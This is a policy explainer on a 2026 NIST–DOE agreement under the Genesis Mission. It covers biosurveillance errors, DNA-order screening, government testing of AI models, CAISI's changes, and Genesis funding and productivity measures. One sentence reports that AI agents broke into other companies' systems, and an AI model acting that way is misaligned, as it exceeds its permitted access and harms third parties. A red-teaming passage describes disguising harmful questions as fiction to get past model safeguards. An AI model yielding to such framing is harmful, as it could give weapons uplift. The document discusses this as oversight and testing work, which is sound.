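It would do this with reference samples. NIST has produced DNA samples from bacteria and from people, with genomes it has studied in detail. If a laboratory adds a known amount of DNA from a harmless microbe to its wastewater, it can measure how much of that DNA the sequencing detects. Say one city's laboratory detects half of the added DNA and finds 200 fragments of a virus, while another city's detects a quarter and finds 100. The virus seems twice as common in the first city, but after correction the figure is 400 in both. An AI model that used the raw counts might wrongly report an outbreak in the first city because its laboratory detects more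 of the DNA.

### Where false alarms come from

Contamination is a common cause. The chemicals that laboratories use to extract DNA often contain traces of bacterial DNA, and a sample with little DNA of its own can seem full of these bacteria. Laboratories can catch this by also processing a blank sample, which should contain no DNA.

Gaps and errors in databases also cause false alarms. Scientists have never sequenced most of the microbes in soil and water, so an unknown sequence usually belongs to something ordinary. Some genomes in the databases have the wrong name or contain pieces of another organism. Harmless bacteria can share long stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives, so a short fragment may not be enough to tell them apart. A laboratory's results may also shift suddenly when it starts using a new sequencing machine.

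Combining sources reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. A program might monitor 500 places, with one system for wastewater and another for hospital data. If each system wrongly flags 1% of places every week, together they produce about ten false alarms a week. If officials respond only when both systems flag the same place, they can expect one false alarm every 20 weeks.

That figure is too optimistic if the two systems share a weakness. For example, the laboratories that test wastewater and those that test patients might use the same faulty database or contaminated chemicals. Waiting for a second signal also takes time, and officials may miss an outbreak that shows up in only one system. A sensible program would therefore order a cheap follow-up test after a single signal and keep expensive responses for cases with more evidence.

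Similar trade-offs arise in NIST's one assigned task, checking orders for synthetic DNA. A screening tool can miss a dangerous order or stop a harmless one. If a company receives 100,000 orders a month and its tool wrongly stops 1% of them, its staff must review 1,000 harmless orders, and the company may be tempted to make the tool less strict. NIST's method would need to measure both kinds of error, using test orders that experts have agreed are dangerous or harmless. Some of those orders would have to stay secret, because a developer who had seen them all could build a tool that passed the test but failed on real orders.

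## How does the agreement relate to the government's testing of AI models?

NIST and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 on testing AI models for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. That memorandum is probably still in force. The August 2026 agreement is about using AI for science. When NIST announced it, NIST did not mention testing advanced models or the NIST center that does this testing.

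### What the 2024 memorandum says

The earlier agreement is public, unlike the new one. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists the parties as DOE, including the NNSA, and the Department of Commerce, represented by NIST. Three officials signed it between July 22 and August 22, 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to evaluate advanced AI models and publish guidance on their safe use, was responsible for most of NIST's work under it.

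The agencies divided the testing by type of threat and by whether the work was classified.

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | NIST leads, DOE also runs tests | DOE runs tests |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | NIST leads | Not assigned |

"Loss of control" means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. DOE also planned to study risks to energy and other critical infrastructure, according to its *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

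NIST was to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both agencies. DOE was to do its best to find time for NIST on its supercomputers and, for staff with security clearances, on classified systems. The two agencies also planned research on privacy, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics to hide whether a particular person's record is in the data.

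The earlier memorandum is not binding and transfers no money. Each agency pays its own costs and names a coordinator, and the coordinators are expected to meet at least once a year. The 2026 memorandum may well contain similar terms. The agencies intended to announce the earlier memorandum within 30 days of signing but took 69 days, so the date of NIST's August announcement does not reliably indicate when it signed the new one.

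### How a joint test could work

If a company were about to release a model and the government wanted to know whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, NIST would first negotiate access. Ideally, the testers would get a version without the usual safeguards, because a model may be able to answer questions that its safeguards make it refuse.

Weapons scientists at a DOE laboratory would then question the model and check whether it supplies steps that are missing from the public literature. Only people who know how a weapon works can grade the answers, and much of what they know is classified, so it makes sense for DOE to lead these tests. Many cyber tests don't require classified information, because testers can give the model a practice network and see whether it breaks in.

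The testers would also try to get past the safeguards on the version meant for the public, which is called red-teaming. For example, they might disguise a question as part of a novel. If they made 500 independent attempts and all failed, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such attempts succeed. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts might still get through about six times, so the testers would need a much larger sample to call the safeguard reliable.

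Finally, DOE could brief NIST staff who have clearances and need to know the result. Other staff, and the public, might learn very little.

### What came of the 2024 memorandum?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute reached its first agreements with developers in the same month that the last official signed the agreement between NIST and the Department of Energy. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That fall, the Department of Commerce said it had completed a test of a new advanced model before its release.

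In November 2024 the institute formed a group to test AI for national security risks, with members from six parts of the government. The Department of Energy's *The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce* (2024) lists the department among them. The Defense Department, DHS, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health also joined without having signed the memorandum, so it's hard to say how much the memorandum contributed.

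NIST and DOE don't appear to have published results from any joint test under the memorandum, and it isn't clear which tests they run together now. They may have done work that isn't public, because they would have to keep the most sensitive results secret.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to test models but concentrated on national security and competition with other countries. NIST said in December 2025 that CAISI leads evaluations of "U.S. and adversary systems" and has voluntary agreements with several developers of advanced models.

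The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The head of NIST, now Arvind Raman, has since also been CAISI's acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on models.

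Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both are possible, but outsiders will find it hard to check for interference while the reports remain unpublished.

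The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Is the 2024 memorandum still in force?

The memorandum is set to run for five years from the last signature, until August 2029. Either side can leave earlier with 30 days' notice, but neither appears to have announced doing so.

The memorandum refers to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The rescission probably did not end the agreement, because the agencies cited the order only as background and relied on laws passed by Congress for their authority to sign.

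It is unclear whether anyone still uses the memorandum. The institute at its center has changed its name twice, and Commerce's coordinator, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025. The agencies can replace a coordinator by written notice, but they have not said publicly whether they have replaced her.

### How do the two agreements compare?

| | 2024 memorandum | 2026 agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|
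| Parties | DOE, including the NNSA, and Commerce, represented by NIST | DOE Office of Science and NIST |
| Purpose | Evaluate AI models and reduce their risks | Use AI to work on the Genesis challenges |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, privacy | Biotechnology, quantum science, materials |
| Stated results | Evaluations, guidelines, test systems, privacy tools | None for the joint work |
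| NIST's testing center | Central to the work | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Five years | Not announced |

The difference in parties matters because the NNSA has the nuclear weapons expertise for the most sensitive tests. If two agencies were planning to expand weapons-related model testing, they would probably include the NNSA.

NIST and DOE could have extended the 2024 memorandum to new subjects by written consent. They wrote a new one instead, perhaps because they regard scientific research as separate from testing, or simply because they did not want to build a Trump program on a Biden agreement.

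The subjects of the agreement and of the government's testing overlap in biology. An AI model that can design a useful microbe might also help someone design a harmful one, so the models that DOE's laboratories build for the Genesis Mission may themselves need testing. The 2024 memorandum could cover this testing, because it applies to "foundation and other AI models", not only to commercial products. It also calls for DOE to adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks, for scientific AI. Neither agency has said whether it will use the memorandum for Genesis models.

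NIST's two centers with MITRE also have some evaluation work. When NIST launched them in December 2025, it said they would develop "technology evaluations" as well as new technology, partly to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. It did not repeat that phrase in August. For a water utility, an evaluation might check whether a defensive agent can tell an intruder from a contractor. That would be useful, but it would not show whether a new OpenAI model could help someone make a pathogen.

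### Did the September order and accord create new testing duties?

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on what he calls "super intelligence" and released an accord with six technology companies. Neither appears to give NIST or DOE any new testing duties.

Trump's order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. For now, both terms have the same legal definition. The order gave Michael Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress.

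The accord covers testing but leaves it to the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

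Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The Associated Press reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to do this monitoring.

It also matters who chooses the outside evaluators. The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims about AI rested entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had selected. An accord that lets each company pick its own auditor would not solve this.

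NIST got its new duties earlier, in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump begins the order by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but he also assigns testing work to several agencies. NIST, the Treasury, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and White House officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Because the order is largely about cybersecurity, this process may cover the classified cyber tests that the 2024 memorandum did not assign to anyone.

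NIST also had to help write a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models to the government. The framework was due on August 1, three days before NIST announced its agreement with the Office of Science. The White House finished it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service does not list DOE among the agencies responsible for the framework.

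Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn have sponsored a bill that would give DOE a much larger role by having it run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). If the bill became law, companies could no longer decline testing, and DOE would have a duty that the 2024 memorandum could not create.

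### Is NIST moving from testing AI to promoting it?

There is a reasonable case that the agreement is part of a shift in NIST's focus from AI safety to innovation. The word "safety" was removed in 2025 from the name of NIST's testing center, the government's main center for testing advanced models, and the center later stopped publishing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the $20 million for the two MITRE centers covers two years, NIST is spending as much on them as the government spends on the testing center. NIST also presented the new agreement entirely in terms of innovation, productivity and American leadership.

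However, an agency can use AI in one program and test it in another. Promoting technology is not a new role for NIST, which has long helped American industry compete. DOE was also pursuing both aims in 2024. Its announcement that year, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, described the department's part in Biden's national security plans for AI and also promoted a program to build the world's most powerful AI systems for science.

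NIST has also taken on more testing work in some areas. It has duties under the June order, and a week before it announced the agreement, it launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will grade models on exclusive data. This helps because developers may have trained their models on public test questions, which inflates the models' scores.

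The agreement is weak evidence that NIST is giving up on testing. It involves a different part of DOE from the one that tests models for nuclear risks, and it does not appear to replace the 2024 memorandum. CAISI's lack of a permanent director and its unpublished reports are better reasons for concern. The agreement could still weaken testing if NIST moves scarce AI specialists to Genesis projects, though NIST has not announced plans to do so. Raman would have to weigh the two needs himself because he runs both NIST and its testing center.

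## Who pays, and how would success be judged?

NIST announced no new money with the agreement. The only sum it has tied to the Genesis Mission is the $20 million for the two MITRE centers, which it awarded seven months before joining. Unless Congress adds money, the two agencies will have to fund NIST's joint work with the Office of Science from their ordinary budgets.

### The $5 billion and the other sums

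Officials have announced much larger amounts for the mission as a whole. These come from different sources, and some are not cash.

| Announced | Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities |
| July 22 | More than $250 million | DOE | 278 research projects |
| July 22 | More than $800 million | Members of the mission's consortium | Computing, AI models, expertise and some direct funding |
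| October 8 | $159 million | DOE | 12 larger research projects |
| October 8 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies | AI tools and computing credits |

Some reports conflate the first two. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) described the $5 billion as a commitment to accelerate research "across 278 projects". That would average $18 million per project, more than DOE offered almost anyone. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Phase I teams get $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II teams get $6 million to $15 million over three years.

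The July awards total a little over $250 million from DOE's budget, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). One nuclear energy project receives $60 million of that. The others average less than $1 million each, so most of the July winners must have received the small awards.

Those awards last only nine months. Phase I teams must apply for the larger awards by December 17, 2026, less than five months after DOE selected them (Stephenson, *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, 2026). Even the first award is not certain, because DOE reserves the right to cancel negotiations with any team it has selected (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

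In October DOE added 12 Phase II projects, averaging about $13 million each, and six Phase I projects. DOE puts the total at 297 projects, one more than the two rounds add up to, and does not explain the difference. The two rounds together come to more than $400 million, but DOE had expected to spend $293.76 million, so it either found more money or counted some of it twice.

The $5 billion would come mostly from agencies' own budgets. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. The agencies' figures cover different periods. NASA's administrator estimated a contribution of over $100 million "over the next few years", while the Defense Department gave sums for two particular years. Funding for the department's largest named project, a computing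 system for biological defense, would grow from $30 million in fiscal year 2026 to $150 million in 2027, as Skinner reported for the innovation policy group SSTI. If the White House counted all of the department's planned $1.3 billion for 2027, about a quarter of the $5 billion depended on a budget that Congress had not passed.

Companies' contributions are harder to value. The Department of Energy (2026) said the $800 million announced in July included computing credits, cloud services, access to AI models, scientific expertise and some direct funding. Google's part was $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. A credit with a list price of $1 million probably costs the company less than that to provide, and a laboratory can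 spend it only on that company's products.

The July and October figures probably overlap, so adding them would also be wrong. They total $3.2 billion, but in late November Wilkinson put industry's combined commitment at $2.5 billion.

The White House announced the October pledges at a science summit as part of a $6 billion package, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). Company money therefore made up two fifths of the package, which also included initiatives outside Genesis, such as experiments with peer review.

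### What Congress has given the two agencies

The Department of Energy's Office of Science had $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2025. The White House requested $7.09 billion for 2026, a 13.9% cut, according to the department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress instead provided $8.4 billion, including money it moved from the 2021 infrastructure law (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*).

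The White House asked for a similar cut for 2027, to $7.14 billion. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, breaks it down by division:

| Division | Proposed change for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Biological and Environmental Research | −54% |
| Basic Energy Sciences | −20% |
| High Energy Physics | −9% |
| Nuclear Physics | −9% |
| Fusion Energy Sciences | −6% |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | −1% |

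The two deepest cuts would fall on the divisions most relevant to the agreement with NIST. Basic Energy Sciences pays for materials research and for the X-ray and neutron sources, while Biological and Environmental Research pays for much of the biology. Biotechnology might be cut by less than 54%, because the White House mainly wants to end atmospheric and environmental research. DOE says it wants to invest more in quantum research, which is spread across all the divisions.

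The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, outside the Office of Science. Most of the justification concerned three supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The money would have come from funds Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects, and both chambers rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. As of early December, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget, and DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

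NIST has a much smaller budget. Congress gave it about $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, including money for buildings and local projects. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, but Congress did not accept the cut. A joint project costing $10 million a year would be negligible for the Office of Science but noticeable for NIST, so DOE's budget probably matters more to the agreement's chances of success.

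### Is the White House cutting science while promoting Genesis?

Critics say the mission's goals are hard to reconcile with the administration's budgets. AIP reported that Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed Genesis. But she said the government had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science, ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". DOE's table shows that the proposed cut for 2026 was about twice that size.

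The White House has proposed a much deeper cut to NSF, of 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that $300 million for DOE's challenges was "a good thing to do", but that he worried about the NSF cut. NSF has promised Genesis more than $500 million for test beds and datasets, which is about 6% of its current annual budget but 12.5% of the proposed one. NSF will probably spread the spending over several years, but other researchers would still have less to share.

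Kratsios acknowledged in July that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he wasn't aware of the details. He argued that NSF should be "more deliberative" in choosing research because fewer of its grants were aiming for groundbreaking ideas. That is an argument for choosing different projects, but it doesn't explain why a country that wants to double its scientific productivity should more than halve NSF's budget.

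Gil, by contrast, asks for more money. He said in April that Congress had given the mission "fantastic support" but that the United States would need more to stay ahead of China. In November he told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. His praise for Congress is consistent with the budget figures, since Congress gave the Office of Science about $1.3 billion more for 2026 than the White House requested. But his position is awkward, because his own administration has twice asked Congress to shrink the office he oversees.

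### Did DOE take the money from other research?

In March 2026, physicists told ScienceInsider they expected DOE to squeeze their programs to help pay for Genesis. DOE had just announced that it would merge its nuclear physics and high energy physics divisions. In his November interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

Some of the evidence supports the physicists. Stephenson, who directs DOE's nuclear physics research, told scientists in June that the $293.76 million for Genesis awards would come from "prior and current fiscal year funds". DOE was therefore using money it already had, at least some of which it could have spent on other research. The sum is more than half the $500 million maximum announced in the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Releases Annual Open Call* for research in all the office's fields.

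But $293.76 million is only about 3.5% of the Office of Science's budget, and five other DOE offices took part in the competition, so the Office of Science's share may be smaller. Some of the money also goes back to the same fields. One of the October awards is for MIT-led calculations in particle physics, and another is for software to design and run particle accelerators. Physicists could therefore gain or lose funding depending on how well their work suits AI.

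The size of any cut to nuclear physics research depends on which budget Congress passes. Research makes up about $210 million, or 24%, of the nuclear physics program's $866 million. The White House's 2027 request would cut that research by $62.1 million, nearly a third. The version before the House in June would cut it by about $10 million, or 5%. Both would provide $200 million for a new particle collider, so research grants are competing with the collider as well as Genesis.

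DOE could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much each program contributed to the Genesis awards and how much its researchers received from them. It is fair to say that DOE redirected existing money to AI projects, but claiming that any particular physicist lost a grant as a result would require those figures.

### Will there be enough scientists?

In a statement published by AAU, the Energy Sciences Coalition says the proposed $890 million cut to Office of Science research would lead to layoffs at the national laboratories and end projects at universities. The coalition wants Congress to add $420 million instead.

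Liu also quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said a funding shortage had limited the computer science department to three new graduate researchers. The limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts cannot have caused it, though they could make it last longer.

Gil's answer is to train more people, with the goal of a workforce of 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In October DOE announced a $100 million fellowship for students who complete a PhD in four years. If each student costs $100,000 a year, the fellowship would support 250 students for four years. Short courses for working scientists could reach far more people, and the 100,000 presumably includes those who take them. But a course in AI does not replace an experienced scientist who knows how to run a neutron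 source.

So far, Congress has prevented the largest proposed cuts. DOE reported supporting over 22,000 researchers in its 2026 budget request and over 21,000 in its 2027 request. These figures are rounded, but they do not suggest that the office has already lost a large part of its research workforce.

### Could the next president end Genesis?

Trump created the mission by executive order, so a later president could end it the same way. Gil said the mission needs a bipartisan law and more research funding, and that he was in "very active discussions" with members of both chambers (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

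A law could also settle what the mission has to achieve, but it would not guarantee funding. Congress often authorizes a program and later gives it less than the authorized amount, or nothing.

### What would it mean to double productivity?

DOE's goal of doubling productivity within a decade would require compound growth of about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, productivity would rise only 34% over the decade. If it stayed flat for the first three years while DOE built the Platform, it would have to grow about 10.4% a year for the remaining seven.

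Productivity is output divided by input, so it depends on what counts as output and what counts as input. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and a budget of $2 million, and publishes 20 papers a year. It then starts using $1 million worth of AI computing a year and publishes 40.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| Papers per researcher | 2 | 4 | +100% |
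| Papers per $1 million, including the computing | 10 | 13.3 | +33% |
| Papers per $1 million, if a company donates the computing and nobody counts it | 10 | 20 | +100% |

Gil told Axios that the goal was to double the productivity and impact of research *spending*, so the third row would be the best guide. The fourth row matters because companies have promised Genesis so much in free credits. If DOE leaves these credits out of its costs, productivity will seem to rise partly because of the gifts, then seem to fall when the credits run out.

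The number of papers is a poor measure of research output. If 15 of the original 20 papers held up when other laboratories repeated the work, and 20 of the later 40 did, useful output rose by a third while the number of papers doubled. Patents, citations and the time it takes to find a new material have similar weaknesses. "Impact" is even harder to measure, because the benefits of basic research can take decades to appear.

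The baseline matters just as much. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared US productivity growth with the number of researchers and found that research productivity, by this measure, had been halving about every 13 years. The country maintained its growth only by employing many more researchers.

If that decline continued for ten years, research productivity would fall to about 59% of its present level. DOE could then mean either of two very different things:

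- **Twice today's level.** AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.
- **Twice what it would have been without AI.** Productivity would end up only about 17% above today's level.

Neither OSTP nor DOE appears to have published a formula or baseline for measuring R&D productivity, or said who will measure it. Gil has mentioned several outcomes for judging the mission, including AI models made for science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). He has also spoken of a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2028 and commercial fusion plants in the 2030s. These milestones are easier to check than productivity, but DOE could reach them by spending more, without producing more per dollar.

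DOE does not appear to have released the mission's first annual report, which was due in late November and would have been a natural place to set a baseline.

### Why faster analysis may not be enough

A research project has several stages, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

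Suppose a materials project takes ten months, with five for planning, analysis and writing and five for making and measuring samples. If AI makes the planning, analysis and writing ten times faster, they take half a month and the whole project takes 5.5 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the project would still take five months, so its speed could only double.

This is a good argument for spending Genesis money on autonomous laboratories as well as AI models. It also helps explain why better predictions of new materials have not led to an equal increase in the number that chemists make.

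### What studies have found about AI and scientific output

The best recent studies find that scientists who use AI publish more. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). It estimated from signs in the text when each author had begun writing with a language model, then compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had not. Authors who adopted AI posted about a third more papers on one large preprint server and over 50% more on two others.

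Complex writing used to be a sign that a paper was more likely to be published, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite among papers written with AI. Their results don't prove that AI caused the whole increase in papers, since people may start using it when they already have several to write. They do show why a count of papers, which ignores quality, would be a bad way to judge Genesis.

Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, using a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by about 5%, apparently because scientists who use AI move toward problems that already have plenty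 of data.

The threefold difference is larger than the gain DOE is targeting, but AI may not have caused all of it. The AI users may have had more money, larger teams or more ambition to begin with. Much of the research in the study also predates today's language models, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

An experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers decide who uses AI. Becker and colleagues at the evaluation group METR ran one for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason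 for DOE not to rely on surveys of its scientists.

In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data behind a study that had seemed to provide the evidence Genesis needs. The study, released in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product prototypes rose by 17%. Prominent economists had praised the paper, and newspapers had covered it widely, before MIT's statement.

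In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 44% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that AI helps materials scientists, though MIT's decision doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

### How DOE could measure the effect of Genesis

DOE could run a much better study with its own records. It received over 5,000 proposals for the Genesis awards and has chosen about 6% of them. Suppose reviewers scored each proposal out of 100 and DOE funded those above 85. Teams that scored 86 and 84 would be very similar, so if the first group produced much better research over the next three years, the award would probably be the reason.

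That comparison would measure the combined effect of money and AI. To separate them, DOE could hold a lottery for computing credits among teams that already have funding, whenever they ask for more credits than are available. Independent scientists could then judge the results without knowing which teams had won.

The White House has shown some interest in research of this kind. In July, Kratsios and budget director Russell Vought told science agencies to give more attention to the "science of science-funding", the study of which programs have the greatest impact. They gave the agencies 90 days to plan how to do this. Genesis would be an obvious place to start, but DOE would need to record the baseline soon, before most of its laboratories have changed how they work.

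To judge whether their agreement had worked, NIST and the Office of Science would need narrower measures than national productivity, such as the number of samples a laboratory has to make to find a material of a given quality, and how often a second laboratory gets the same result. Their joint projects would be too small a part of American research to have a visible effect on national figures. NIST would also have to publish a starting figure for its tenfold drone goal.
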